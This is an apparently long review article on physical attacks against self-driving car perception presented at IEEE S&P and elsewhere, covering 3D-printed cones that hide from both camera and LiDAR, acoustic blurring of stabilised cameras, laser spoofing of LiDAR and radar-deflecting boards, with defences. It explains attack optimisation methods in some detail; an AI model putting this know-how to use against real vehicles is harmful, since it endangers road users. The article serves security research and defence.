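# Physical attacks on self-driving car perception at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

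## How self-driving cars detect obstacles and how researchers attack them

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects. If the list is wrong, the car may hit an obstacle or brake hard for no reason. A physical attack tries to cause these errors by altering the car's surroundings or the signals reaching its sensors, without breaking into its software. The attacker might leave an odd-looking object on the road, aim sound at a camera or point a laser at a sensor. Security researchers have tried all of these, and since 2021 some of their studies have appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference.

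### From sensor to brake

Suppose a traffic cone stands in the lane 30 metres ahead. The camera records it as a patch of coloured pixels, which show its texture in detail but don't directly measure its distance. LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, measures the distance. If a pulse takes time *t* to reach an object and return, the object is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. For the cone, *t* is about 200 billionths of a second. The LiDAR sends pulses in many directions and returns a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan. The cone appears there as a small cluster of points with roughly the cone's shape but no colour.

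*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes industry systems in which software first rotates and shifts this data and discards irrelevant regions. Because a LiDAR can deliver millions of points per second, many systems also divide the space around the car into cells and replace the points in each cell with a few summary numbers, such as their average height. The most popular industrial designs also flatten the cells into a two-dimensional overhead map.

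Two neural networks then detect objects, one in the image and one in the point cloud. Each draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a class (cone, car, pedestrian) and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold, so an attacker who wants to hide the cone only has to lower its score below that threshold.

Multi-sensor fusion then combines the camera and LiDAR results into one list of objects. The rest of the system tracks those objects, predicts where they will go, plans a path and controls the steering and brakes. Slides published by AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises car software, show this sequence and mark published attacks along it, including attacks on traffic-sign and road-obstacle detection.

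At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres each second and needs about 16 metres to stop with firm braking. If the cone is 30 metres away, the system has around one second to detect it and start braking. Missing the cone in one camera frame does little harm, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later and the tracking software can fill in the missed detection. An attack has to hide the cone for most of the approach. So the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack works, means little unless readers know whether a trial was a frame, a position of the car or a whole drive.

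Cars may also have an automatic emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors, but Cao and colleagues do not think it rules out a crash. They cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular car models failed to avoid a collision 60% of the time, and they add that the vehicle behind may hit a car that stops abruptly.

### Why a second sensor should help

Engineers either write fusion rules by hand or train a neural network to do the fusion. With hand-written rules, a program waits for the camera and LiDAR networks to finish, then matches camera boxes to LiDAR boxes and decides which result takes priority. Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, use such rules. A trained fusion network combines either the finished results or intermediate data from the camera and LiDAR networks. According to Cao and colleagues, learned fusion can mix the two sources more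 deeply and so may be more accurate. Hand-written rules make it easier to swap in a different detector, trace a mistake to its cause and put safety requirements directly into the code.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on perception, observes that cars increasingly combine cameras, LiDAR, radar and other sensors. Designers adopted this fusion mainly for accuracy, since each sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Fusion has also gained a reputation as a defence. If an attacker fools only the camera, the LiDAR network can still report the cone, and the cone can stay on the list.

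Cao and colleagues argue that as long as one source remains free of attack, some possible fusion algorithm could use it to detect or prevent the attack. The algorithm in a particular car may not do so. Suppose the camera network gives a traffic cone a score of 0.2, the LiDAR network gives it 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. A rule that accepts an object when either sensor reports it will keep the cone, while a rule that requires both will drop it. However, the first rule also lets an attacker add a phantom obstacle by fooling a single sensor. Nothing in the data shows which sensor is under attack. Learned fusion may balance these risks more subtly, but nobody specified that balance explicitly, and the network's behavior is harder to predict when the sensors disagree.

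Whatever the algorithm, the argument depends on an attacker not fooling all the sensors at once. A similar assumption is reasonable for ordinary faults. If a camera and a LiDAR each missed one cone in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same cone about one time in ten thousand. But an attacker has good reason to look for a cause that affects both sensors.

Until 2021, there were practical reasons to think that a single cause that could fool both cameras and LiDAR would be hard to find. A sticker changes an object's colour but barely affects its shape, so the LiDAR point cloud barely changes. Lasers had fooled LiDAR perception, but nobody had studied whether they could also fool the neural networks that process a car's camera images. An attacker could use a sticker and a laser together, but this would cost more, be easier to notice and require precise timing between the two.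 The 2021 study looked instead for a single object whose shape would mislead both sensors.

More recent work suggests that fusion networks are easy to fool when an attacker alters both inputs. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, 2025) reports that such attacks almost always succeeded against models that use both camera and LiDAR. This is strong evidence about the models but weaker evidence about real roads, where an attacker cannot edit the inputs directly and has to produce both changes physically.

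### What attackers know and what they aim for

Many of these attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Let *x* be a camera image and *s*(*x*) the confidence score that the network gives the cone. The attacker searches a permitted set of changes for the *δ* that makes *s*(*x* + *δ*) as small as possible. If the attacker can edit the image file, *δ* may be a faint alteration to every pixel. On a road, the attacker controls only an object or a signal, and the attack has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Attackers therefore often minimise the average score over many simulated views instead of the score in one image. Simulation is almost unavoidable because the search typically takes thousands of steps and, as Cao and colleagues point out, nobody can drive past a new version of the object at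 every step.

The search method depends on what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradient, which measures how the score responds to each small change in the input. The attacker then uses the gradient to change the input in ways that lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or no access to the model at all.

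Cao and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the system by arguing that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its perception software, which other researchers had shown to be possible with Tesla's Autopilot. The attacker could also pick a car that runs open-source code. A white-box attack is therefore feasible for a determined group, though not convenient. It is easier to design the attack against a model the attacker already has and hope it also works on the target, which it sometimes does. Yang found that inputs designed against DAL, a model built on a convolutional network, also badly degraded the performance of BEVFusion, which uses a transformer, a quite different kind of network.

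An attacker can also target the sensor itself by spoofing, which means sending it false signals that it registers as real measurements. For example, a LiDAR can register an attacker's laser pulses as echoes from an object. Attackers can combine spoofing with adversarial examples by using an optimisation program to work out where the laser should place false points.

Attacks also differ in the mistake they are meant to cause, which affects what the car is likely to do. A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, which could lead to a collision. A creating attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist, so the car may stop suddenly in moving traffic. An altering attack makes the detector misclassify a real object. For example, it might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the car might drive through the junction without stopping.

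In a classic 2018 attack, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues placed stickers on stop signs that made a neural network classify them as other signs. The network used only camera images, without LiDAR. In 2019, a team led by Yulong Cao, also a lead author of the 2021 study, presented an attack on LiDAR at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). They showed that laser pulses could add false points to a point cloud, and worked out how to arrange those points so that Apollo's LiDAR detector would report an obstacle in front of the car. Each attack targeted only one kind of sensor, so a defender could still argue that sensor fusion would protect against both.

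### The record at S&P

The engineering association IEEE has held the Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) since 1980, and the May 2026 meeting was the 47th. Reviewers accepted about 12% of submissions in 2021. The 2025 call for papers asks for new research on any aspect of security or privacy. Each accepted paper appears with a short public note giving the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors who find a weakness in a deployed system should normally tell the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication. A paper can be accepted for an attack on open-source software, so acceptance is limited evidence about the cars people ride in.

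At least four S&P papers between 2020 and 2026 describe attacks on the kinds of camera or LiDAR perception that vehicles use. Two date from 2021: the study by Cao and colleagues, and Poltergeist, which uses sound to disturb a camera. PLA-LiDAR, from 2023, uses lasers to attack LiDAR. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Raymond Muller of Purdue University and colleagues, appears in the 2025 proceedings (IEEE, 2025).

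A latency attack delays the list of objects. Detectors typically produce many overlapping boxes and then remove the duplicates, so an image that triggers too many boxes can slow detection. Muller and colleagues study latency attacks that work through the physical world. For the car approaching the cone, a half-second delay would use up half the time available to start braking, even if the list then showed the cone with the correct position and class.

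Other S&P papers cover related topics. One from 2020 presents a general way to formalise the security of analog sensors, and two from 2022 deal with logic faults in drone swarms and robotic vehicles. *mmSpoof*, a 2023 paper from Northeastern University, presents an attack that spoofs car radar without synchronising with the victim, a requirement that had hampered earlier attempts. This matters for sensor fusion because radar, as a third sensor alongside cameras and LiDAR, is a useful check only if the attacker cannot fool it too.

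The computer science bibliography dblp lists the symposium's 2024 papers in *45th SP 2024* (2024), and none of the titles mentions an attack on a vehicle's camera or LiDAR perception. The closest is *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, by Hyungsub Kim and colleagues. Another paper is about taking over a vehicle through smart glasses, which is a different problem. This gap is little evidence that interest had faded, since researchers publish much of their work on these attacks at other security conferences.

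The record for 2026 is less settled. IEEE's *Accepted Artifacts* covers only papers whose code or data the symposium's evaluators confirmed to be publicly available, so it is not a full programme. It includes *Acoustic Hijacking Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems*. A gimbal is a pivoting mount that keeps a camera steady, common on drones. The attack appears from the paper's title to use sound, as in Poltergeist, but nothing in the title refers to cars.

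## The 2021 objects that camera and LiDAR both missed

Cao and colleagues changed the shape of a traffic cone because a dent, unlike a sticker, affects both where LiDAR pulses hit the cone and how it looks in a camera image. Their method could also have changed the cone's colour, but they left the colour alone because changing it would have made the cone more conspicuous and harder to print faithfully.

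Some of the same researchers had already attacked LiDAR alone. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes 3D-printed objects that Apollo's LiDAR detector missed, but a camera might still have detected them. The 2021 attack needed one shape that fooled both the camera and LiDAR networks, even though a dent that lowers one network's confidence score may raise the other's.

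### Searching for the shape

The search starts from a mesh, a digital model that represents a normal cone as flat triangles. A program moves the corners of the triangles, called vertices, then renders the deformed cone for both sensors. It calculates where each LiDAR laser ray would hit the surface and draws the cone into a photograph of the road for the camera. It accounts for the sensors' positions on the car so that both networks receive views of the same object in the same place.

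Let *S* be the normal cone, *S′* the deformed one and *t* a small random shift or rotation. The program looks for the *S′* that minimises the average, over many choices of *t*, of

*s*<sub>camera</sub>(*t*(*S′*)) + *s*<sub>LiDAR</sub>(*t*(*S′*)) + *λR*(*S′*, *S*)

while no vertex moves further than a limit *ε* along any axis. The first two terms are the confidence scores that the two networks give the cone. The third is a penalty, with weight *λ*, for rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and for shapes that sink below the road. At each step the program uses the gradient to move the vertices, pulls back any vertex that has passed the limit, and continues until neither network detects the cone.

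Adding the two scores also avoids optimizing through the hand-written fusion rules in Apollo and Autoware.AI, which have no usable gradient. If neither network reports the cone, the rules cannot add it to the list. Cao and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object, a strict standard because a single miss would be enough under some rules.

### Getting gradients through the grid

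The LiDAR network receives only summary numbers for each grid cell, such as a count of its points, and this blocks the gradient. A point counts as 1 if it is inside a cell and 0 if it is outside. If the program moves a vertex slightly, the laser point on it usually stays in the same cell and the count doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. If the point crosses into another cell, the count jumps and has no gradient. In both cases, the program can't use the gradient to work out which way to move the vertex.

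Cao and colleagues got around this by letting each point belong partly to each of the eight nearest cells. To calculate a point's share in a cell one unit wide, they subtracted its distance from the cell's centre along each axis from 1 and multiplied the three results. In the paper's example, the point is at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and the cell that contains it is centred at (1, 1, 0), so the share is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The share changes smoothly as the point moves, but its true value is 1, and the other 0.496 goes to seven cells that don't contain the point. The program would therefore be designing a cone for a blurred version of the detector's grid.

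The remedy is to replace each distance *d* with ½ + ½ tanh(*μ*(*d* − ½)), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve and *μ* sets how steeply it rises. Distances below half a cell become almost 0 and larger ones become almost 1. All three distances in the example are below half a cell, so each factor is about 1 and so is their product. For the cell centred at (0, 0, 0), two of the distances are above half a cell, so the point's share falls from 0.054 to about 0. The program can then add up the shares to count the points in a cell, and calculate heights and brightness in a similar way.

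In a test on 20 scenes, the attack always succeeded at the chosen steepness, but success fell to 75% with a curve ten times gentler and to 60% with one ten times steeper. A gentle curve leaves the grid blurred, while a very steep one probably works badly because it is almost the original jump.

### Tests on recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues first inserted their objects digitally into 100 single-frame scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. The objects were a cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in, each placed 7 metres ahead of the vehicle. The researchers chose scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version of the object. They paired two LiDAR networks, from different versions of Apollo, with two camera networks, Apollo's own and the YOLO v3 network included in Autoware.AI. In every pairing they tried,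 both networks missed the cone and the bench in all 100 scenes. Both missed the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pairing.

The deformations were small. With a limit of 2 cm along each axis, the cone's vertices moved a little over 3 cm on average. Against Apollo's newer networks, success with the cone fell to 93% with a 1 cm limit and 76% with a 0.5 cm limit.

An ordinary battered cone would probably not have the same effect. When Cao and colleagues applied random dents of about the same average size, only 8% of the cones went undetected by both networks. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best shapes found so far and needs no gradient. It succeeded in only 9% of scenes, despite trying twice as many shapes. This suggests how well black-box attacks might work, since they would have to search in a similar way. On their project page,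 Cao and colleagues say that success could be higher with more computing time.

The attacker in these tests had a considerable advantage, however, because the program searched for a separate shape for each scene, with the background available in advance. In practice, the attacker would have to record the chosen road beforehand, as the paper assumes.

A cone that works at 7 metres may not work at 20, so Cao and colleagues also tried random positions between 5 and 35 metres ahead. Averaged over positions and scenes, both networks missed the cone more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% when the search had not averaged over shifts and rotations. The average doesn't show at what distances the networks detected the cone. The tracking software might dismiss scattered detections as noise, but a cluster of detections at 25 metres could let the car stop. The test kept the cone within 10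 cm of the centre line of the car's path.

The team showed rendered road scenes to 105 drivers to test whether people would notice anything odd. About 60% accepted the attack cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal cone and more than for two cones with ordinary damage. But about 40% rejected even the normal cone, perhaps because the rendering looked artificial, so the study is better evidence of how the cones compare than of how a printed cone would look on a road.

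The paper also reports that objects designed for one pairing of a LiDAR network and a camera network fooled another pairing about 75% of the time. This is limited evidence that the attack would work on an unfamiliar car, because the four pairings came from only two LiDAR networks and two camera networks. Four of the six ways to choose two pairings have a network in common, so the attacker had often already designed the object against one of the target's two networks. On their project page, Cao and colleagues accept that two open-source systems may be too few to support a general conclusion.

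### Printed objects and simulated crashes

For a test on a real road, the researchers printed a deformed cube 75 cm across, meant to pass for a rock, and manually drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around it. The LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5, an older version, detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary box of the same size. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the 108 frames are not separate trials. At ten scans a second, a common rate for such a sensor, they cover about eleven seconds of driving around one object.

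The project page describes this test as covering the camera too. The paper's more detailed account says that the team lost access to the car and had real-vehicle results only for LiDAR, so it is safer to treat the cube as evidence about LiDAR alone.

In a test without the car, Cao and colleagues built a 1:6.67 scale road in their laboratory from printed sheets of paper. They placed a small printed cone on it, recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR, and scaled up the point clouds. Out of 20 random positions, at least one of Apollo's two newer networks detected the normal cone at 19, while both missed the attack cone at 18. The same attack cone worked at 17 positions when they replaced the LiDAR network with the older one.

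This is the paper's only physical test of both sensors together, and its serious weakness is that the cone would have been only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors at full scale. The paper gives 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h), so a car at that speed would already be too close to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car could stop within 3.5 metres only below about 18 mph. To cause a crash at ordinary speeds, the sensors would have to miss the cone from further away, where the team tested both sensors only with rendered cones. The researchers chose that area because the normal cone was easiest to detect there. But the positions all lay within a square about 40 cm across at full scale, and the search had used images and point clouds from the same miniature set.

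The team tested the attack end to end in the LGSVL simulator, with Apollo 5.0 driving a virtual car along a single-lane road at 30 km/h. The car hit the attack cone in all 100 drives and stopped before the normal cone in all 100. Both networks missed the attack cone in every frame, so the tracking software never received a detection of it. The test shows that a missed object can lead Apollo to a collision. It is weaker evidence of how often that would happen, because the 100 drives repeated one scenario, with slight differences from randomness in the simulation and delays between software modules.

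The team did not run an end-to-end test with a real car driving at one of the objects, citing cost and safety. The 100% collision rate therefore comes from simulation, and the real-road evidence involves a different object, an older network and a single sensor.

### Defences that helped a little

Since the attack depends on small details of shape, blurring them is an obvious defence. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of simplifying or compressing the sensor data. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the normal cone harder to detect. Stronger smoothing eventually helped the attacker, because the networks began to miss normal cones as well.

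Another defense is to retrain a detector on examples of the attack. The researchers could do this only with YOLO v3, because Baidu had not released the training data for Apollo's networks. Retraining reduced the attack's success rate with the bench to 69%. Generating new attacks during training reduced it only to 95%, possibly because the team had to use a weak version of the attack to save computing time.

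An attack that works two times in three is still a serious problem, and these figures may overstate how well the defences work. The attacker did not adapt to the defences, and the paper notes that earlier researchers had defeated all four kinds of data simplification by designing attacks with the defence in mind.

Cao and colleagues also proposed adding radar, or adding cameras or LiDARs that view the same area from different positions. A shape that evades detection from one viewpoint may be detected from another. They did not test either proposal, and they warned that an object's shape may affect radar too.

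### Does radar close the gap?

Later work fooled radar as well as camera and LiDAR, using a different method from the cone's. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, used small boards to hide a parked car. Each board has a colour pattern to mislead the camera network and a smooth metal surface that reflects radar waves away from the sensor, like a tilted mirror. The board also blocks some of the laser points on the car and adds others. The optimisation therefore chooses the boards' positions and angles as well as their size and pattern.

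The researchers drove a car carrying all three sensors towards the parked car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, while two drones held the boards in place. Without the boards, each sensor's detector found the parked car in at least 97% of 343 frames. With the boards, all three detectors missed it in 90% of 351 frames. Beyond 15 metres, all three missed it in every frame, and between 5 and 10 metres, at least one found it in 24% of frames. These distances matter much more for braking than those in the miniature test. The attack also worked when the team disguised the boards as an advertisement and part of a roof sign and fixed them to the parked car, which is a more plausible setup than using drones.

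So radar doesn't guarantee protection, but it may still make the attacker's job harder. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier attack that puts a specially shaped object on a car's roof. In rendered KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the object hid the car from the camera almost every time and from LiDAR about half the time, but radar detected the car in every scene. Nobody seems to have tested the 2021 cone this way, and radar may not detect it because a cone is a much smaller target than a car.

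Zhu and colleagues fed the detection results from the test with the boards into Apollo's planning software, which steered a virtual car into the parked one in both scenes they tried. They did not test the boards in a real end-to-end drive. Khan and colleagues found similar gaps in their review of 48 studies, with little real-world testing and few attacks on fusion of any kind. Even *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers an attacker who alters either the camera data or the radar data, but never both.

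### Fusion by neural network

The 2021 tests covered only hand-written fusion rules. Cao and colleagues expected their method to work on learned fusion too, because the program could lower the fused confidence score directly. Later results largely support that expectation.

Yang's team used the 2021 method to shape an object for a car's roof and added a printed patch on the back to mislead the cameras. They tested the combination in a simulator on DAL, which fuses camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. When they attacked only the camera images, DAL still scored 0.20 for cars, while a related camera-only network scored 0.00, so the LiDAR data gave DAL some protection. When they attacked both sensors, DAL also scored 0.00. But these detectors were weak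 in the simulator even without an attack. BEVFormer, another network in the study, scored only 0.24 for cars under those conditions.

Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in six other fusion networks. In rendered KITTI scenes, the networks detected every target car before the attack and at most 10% afterwards. The team also measured each network's reliance on each sensor by attacking one sensor at a time and recording the change in the final confidence score. For BEVFusion, LiDAR accounted for 81% of the effect and the camera for 19%. A simpler method that merges finished detections relied almost equally on three sensors. A car with several sensors can therefore still depend mostly on one, in which case an attacker may not need an object that fools them all. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an attack, which defeats several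 fusion designs by adding false LiDAR points that match the camera image.

### How far the results carry over

An attack's success against one detector is a poor guide to its success against another. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a common framework for testing adversarial objects, because few earlier teams had shared their code or set-ups. Their objects sit on a car's roof and are meant to hide the car from LiDAR alone, so the work doesn't repeat the 2021 experiment. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, their best-known version of the attack reduced the average precision of PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR network, by 44%, but that of SECOND, another widely used network, by only 17%.

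A plain ball on the roof also worked, reducing precision by 10% to 26%, depending on the detector. When the team moved the objects from KITTI to simulated data, the ball did about as well as the optimised shapes against three of the five detectors. Part of the optimised shapes' effect may therefore come from putting any unfamiliar object on a car. The 2021 study is less open to this doubt, because its normal cones, benches and boxes served as controls and the detectors usually found them. But the variation between detectors is a good reason not to extend Apollo's results to other companies' cars. *OBJVanish* (2025) similarly reported that, in simulation, changing the attributes of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, although combinations of objects did better.

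Defences have improved too, though they may not work against the 2021 cone. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a filter between the LiDAR and the detector. A generative model estimates where the surface of a hidden vehicle should be, and the filter removes nearby points that don't belong to it. The filter needs no advance knowledge of the attacking object, and the team reports high detection rates with little delay in simulated and physical tests. This approach makes sense when an object is hiding a car. But the cone is itself the obstacle, so removing its points would hide it from the detector, and the car could still hit it unless it treated the removal as a warning.

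The filter also looks for points that an attacker has added. *Invisible but Detected* (2025) describes an attack that instead creates false "shadows", patches where the LiDAR gets no usable return. In physical tests at 10 metres, it succeeded up to 100% of the time against PointPillars. A defender would need another way to deal with missing points. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) proposes generating several new detection networks while the car is running and combining their results, so that an attacker can't prepare an object against a fixed target.

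## Sound against cameras (2021) and lasers against LiDAR (2023)

Poltergeist uses sound to make a car's camera sense the road wrongly, and PLA-LiDAR does the same to LiDAR with laser pulses. Unlike the deformed cone, these attacks don't change what is in front of the car. The attacker doesn't have to print anything, but has to get a signal into one small sensor on a moving car, which is much harder than doing it on a laboratory bench.

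### How a sound blurs a picture

A camera that moves during an exposure takes a blurred picture, so many cameras have an image stabiliser. A motion sensor measures the movement, and the stabiliser compensates by shifting the lens or image chip the opposite way, or by correcting the picture in software. The motion sensor contains a tiny mass that shifts when the camera moves. Sound near the mass's natural frequency also moves it, so the sensor registers movement that didn't happen. Earlier researchers had learned to keep these false readings steady for several seconds.

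In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues worked out what the false reading does to the picture. The stabiliser corrects for the imaginary movement and so creates the kind of blur it should prevent. Each pixel becomes an average of the pixels that pass over it during the exposure. If the false reading is a sideways acceleration *a*, an object at distance *u* smears across the image chip by

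*L* = *f a T*² / (2*u*)

where *f* is the focal length and *T* the exposure time. This is the distance that something covers from rest under that acceleration, ½*aT*², shrunk by the factor *f*/*u* that the lens applies to everything at distance *u*.

A false rotation at angular speed *ω* around the viewing axis turns the picture through an angle *ωT* during an exposure of length *T*, however far away the objects are. The team produced a false reading of 0.5 radians per second in a phone. At that speed, with an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, a point 600 pixels from the centre of rotation smears over 6 pixels.

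Blur changes the outlines that object detectors depend on. In a preliminary test with Photoshop's blur filters, the YOLO v3 detector stopped recognizing a car as the blur increased, detected a boat where there was nothing of interest, and misclassified another car as a bottle.

### Choosing the blur

In the team's model, the attacker controls false accelerations along three axes and one false rotation. To hide an object, a program looks for the four values that give the object the lowest confidence score, with a penalty for heavy blur and a cap on the size of the false readings the sound can produce. To create an object, the program looks for values that give high confidence in the chosen class at a place that overlaps existing objects as little as possible. To alter an object, it looks for values that give high confidence in the wrong class at the object's original position.

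Ji and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead of a gradient because the attack is black-box, with access only to the detector's boxes, classes and scores. The program tries a few blurs and fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the four numbers. It uses the model to pick the next blur, balancing promising values against unexplored ones, then updates the model and repeats.

This works far better than the gradient-free search for the cone's shape because it has only four numbers to set, whereas that search had to place every vertex. The attacker still needs a camera of the same model to study and a clear picture of the scene to optimise on.

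### From simulated blur to a moving car

In simulation, the team applied computed blur to 200 images from each of two road datasets and tested five detectors, including Apollo's. Every hiding attack worked. The main success rates for creating and altering attacks, 87.9% and 95.1%, are for "scenario-targeted" attacks, which have fairly broad goals. A creating attack succeeded if the detector reported any of six classes that matter for driving, such as a person, a car or a stop sign. An altering attack had to turn an object from those six classes into something outside them, or the reverse.

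Ji and colleagues then fixed a Samsung S20 phone inside an Audi Q3 to serve as the car's camera, put an ultrasonic speaker about 10 cm from it and drove around a city at 20 to 30 km/h. They tested each type of attack once on a city street, at a crossroads, in a tunnel and on a campus road. At each location, they photographed the scene, had a server choose the blur, started the sound and recorded five seconds of video. This gave 12 videos and 1,800 images, which they passed to one detector, Faster R-CNN. No driving system controlled the car, so the car never acted on what the detector missed.

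| Attack | Simulation, broad goal, five detectors | Simulation, specific class, Faster R-CNN | Moving car, specific goal, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Creating | 87.9% | 38–41% | 43.7% |
| Altering | 95.1% | 21–31% | 43.1% |

In the car, the team tried to produce a particular result in each scene, such as a truck on the city street. These creating and altering attacks succeeded at least as often as the simulated attacks that also targeted a specific class. Their success rate appears to halve between the simulation and the car only when the comparison includes simulated attacks without a target class.

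The averages from the car are unreliable, however, because each frame counts as a trial and the 150 frames of one video show nearly the same thing. There were effectively only four attempts at each type of attack. Creating a truck on the city street worked in 17% of frames and creating a bus at the crossroads in 76%, so a different choice of goals could have changed the average considerably.

The hiding result is more robust. Even in the scene where hiding worked least often, the detector missed the target in 95% of frames, and in five seconds at those speeds the car covers 28 to 42 metres. Tracking software can't fill in a gap that long. Hiding also needs little precision, since any sufficiently heavy blur may work, whereas creating a false truck requires a specific blur in a specific place.

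### Whether it would work on a car's own camera

The attack works only if the camera's stabiliser relies on a motion sensor, because otherwise the false reading has no effect on the picture. Ji and colleagues write that autonomous vehicles commonly use such stabilisers, but they conclude that "it's not clear what products today are at risk." They present the work as a way to protect future vehicles. The phone they tested is a reasonable stand-in for a stabilised camera, but the test doesn't show that any car on sale has the weakness.

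Distance also limits the attack. By using more power, the team produced the same false reading from about 1.1 metres away. That range might be enough for a speaker hidden on the car or a hijacked speaker already inside it, but it is far short of what a roadside speaker aimed at passing traffic would need. The paper lists all three as possible attacks.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no end-to-end test on a real autonomous vehicle's cameras, that they modelled the stabiliser as ideal, and that they optimised each attack for a single image. They suggest surrounding the motion sensor with sound-absorbing material, filtering its signal before digitising it, and adding a microphone to detect the attack. A second stabiliser that uses only the pixels could remove some of the blur. They also recommend adding LiDAR or radar, which sound aimed at a camera's motion sensor would not affect.

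*Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) used low-pitched sound to shake a camera that had no stabiliser. The team bolted a webcam to a speaker, pointed it at a monitor showing 100 photographs, and ran a recent YOLO detector on the video. At the most disruptive tones, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%, perhaps because the webcam's light autofocus lens vibrated. Sound can therefore affect a camera without a stabiliser, but the effect was far weaker than Poltergeist's. The team chose low tones because they travel further than ultrasound, but the experiment couldn't show this advantage because the webcam was fixed to the speaker.

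### How laser pulses become false points

PLA-LiDAR attacks the sensor that might have caught a blurred camera's mistake. Four of Poltergeist's authors also worked on it.

If an attacker's pulse arrives before the real echo or overpowers it, the LiDAR records a false point at a distance determined by the pulse's arrival time. A timing error of one billionth of a second moves the point by 15 cm.

The attacker can't choose a false point's direction, because the LiDAR places the point along whichever ray it was measuring. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, a 2022 workshop paper from the same group, therefore restricts false points to the LiDAR's rays. Because each ray records at most one point, a false point can replace a real one, which lets the same laser create false objects and hide real ones.

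Timing is the difficulty, because an attacker who waits for each LiDAR pulse before replying can only place points farther away than the attacking laser, since the reply has to travel back. To make an obstacle appear between that laser and the car, the attacker has to predict the LiDAR's next pulses. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), by Jin, Ji and colleagues, describes a device that measures the LiDAR's scanning cycle and schedules its own pulses to match. A program converts the coordinates of the desired shape into signals for the laser.

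The device could inject up to 4,200 points, 20 times more than earlier work. A car just ahead returns about 2,000 points. Earlier attackers could inject only about 200, so they had to find a sparse pattern that a detector would mistake for a car. With thousands of points, an attacker can reproduce the whole car without exploiting a weakness in the detector. Several proposed defences had relied on false objects looking too thin or imprecise to be real, and they are much less effective against a complete one. Another team's object-removal attack, also published in 2023, could displace about 4,000 points, so the increase was less isolated than the factor of 20 suggests.

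Jin and colleagues tested four attacks on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. *Naive hiding* moves an object's points far away. *Record-based creating* appears to replay the points of a real object. The other two, *optimisation-based hiding* and *optimisation-based creating*, search for points that make the detector miss a real object or report a false one.

*Continuous Frame Attack Demos*, a page of videos that appears to accompany the paper, shows attacks that match all four. In one clip, a false wall 60 metres away replaces a pedestrian and a cyclist. In others, the SECOND detector reports a false pedestrian next to a real one, a false pedestrian appears 5 metres from the sensor, and a wall hides a car while the LiDAR is moving. The clips show that each attack can work, but not how often.

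The moving test was also easier than a roadside attack would be. The team aimed the laser by hand from no more than 15 metres, and the laser and its target moved in parallel at the same speed. A roadside attacker would have to track a car as it drove past.

### What nine LiDARs showed

Nearly all earlier spoofing experiments used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, examined nine LiDARs, six of them from a newer generation. With better optics and electronics, the researchers injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm between scans.

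Earlier teams had assumed that a laser could reproduce a chosen pattern accurately. Measurements in 2023 confirmed this, but only for the VLP-16, one of seven sensors in the injection tests. Another older Velodyne fires two lasers at once, so false points arrived in pairs at equal distances. The newer sensors either vary the timing of their pulses at random or give them a "fingerprint", a pattern that the returning echo must match. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other.

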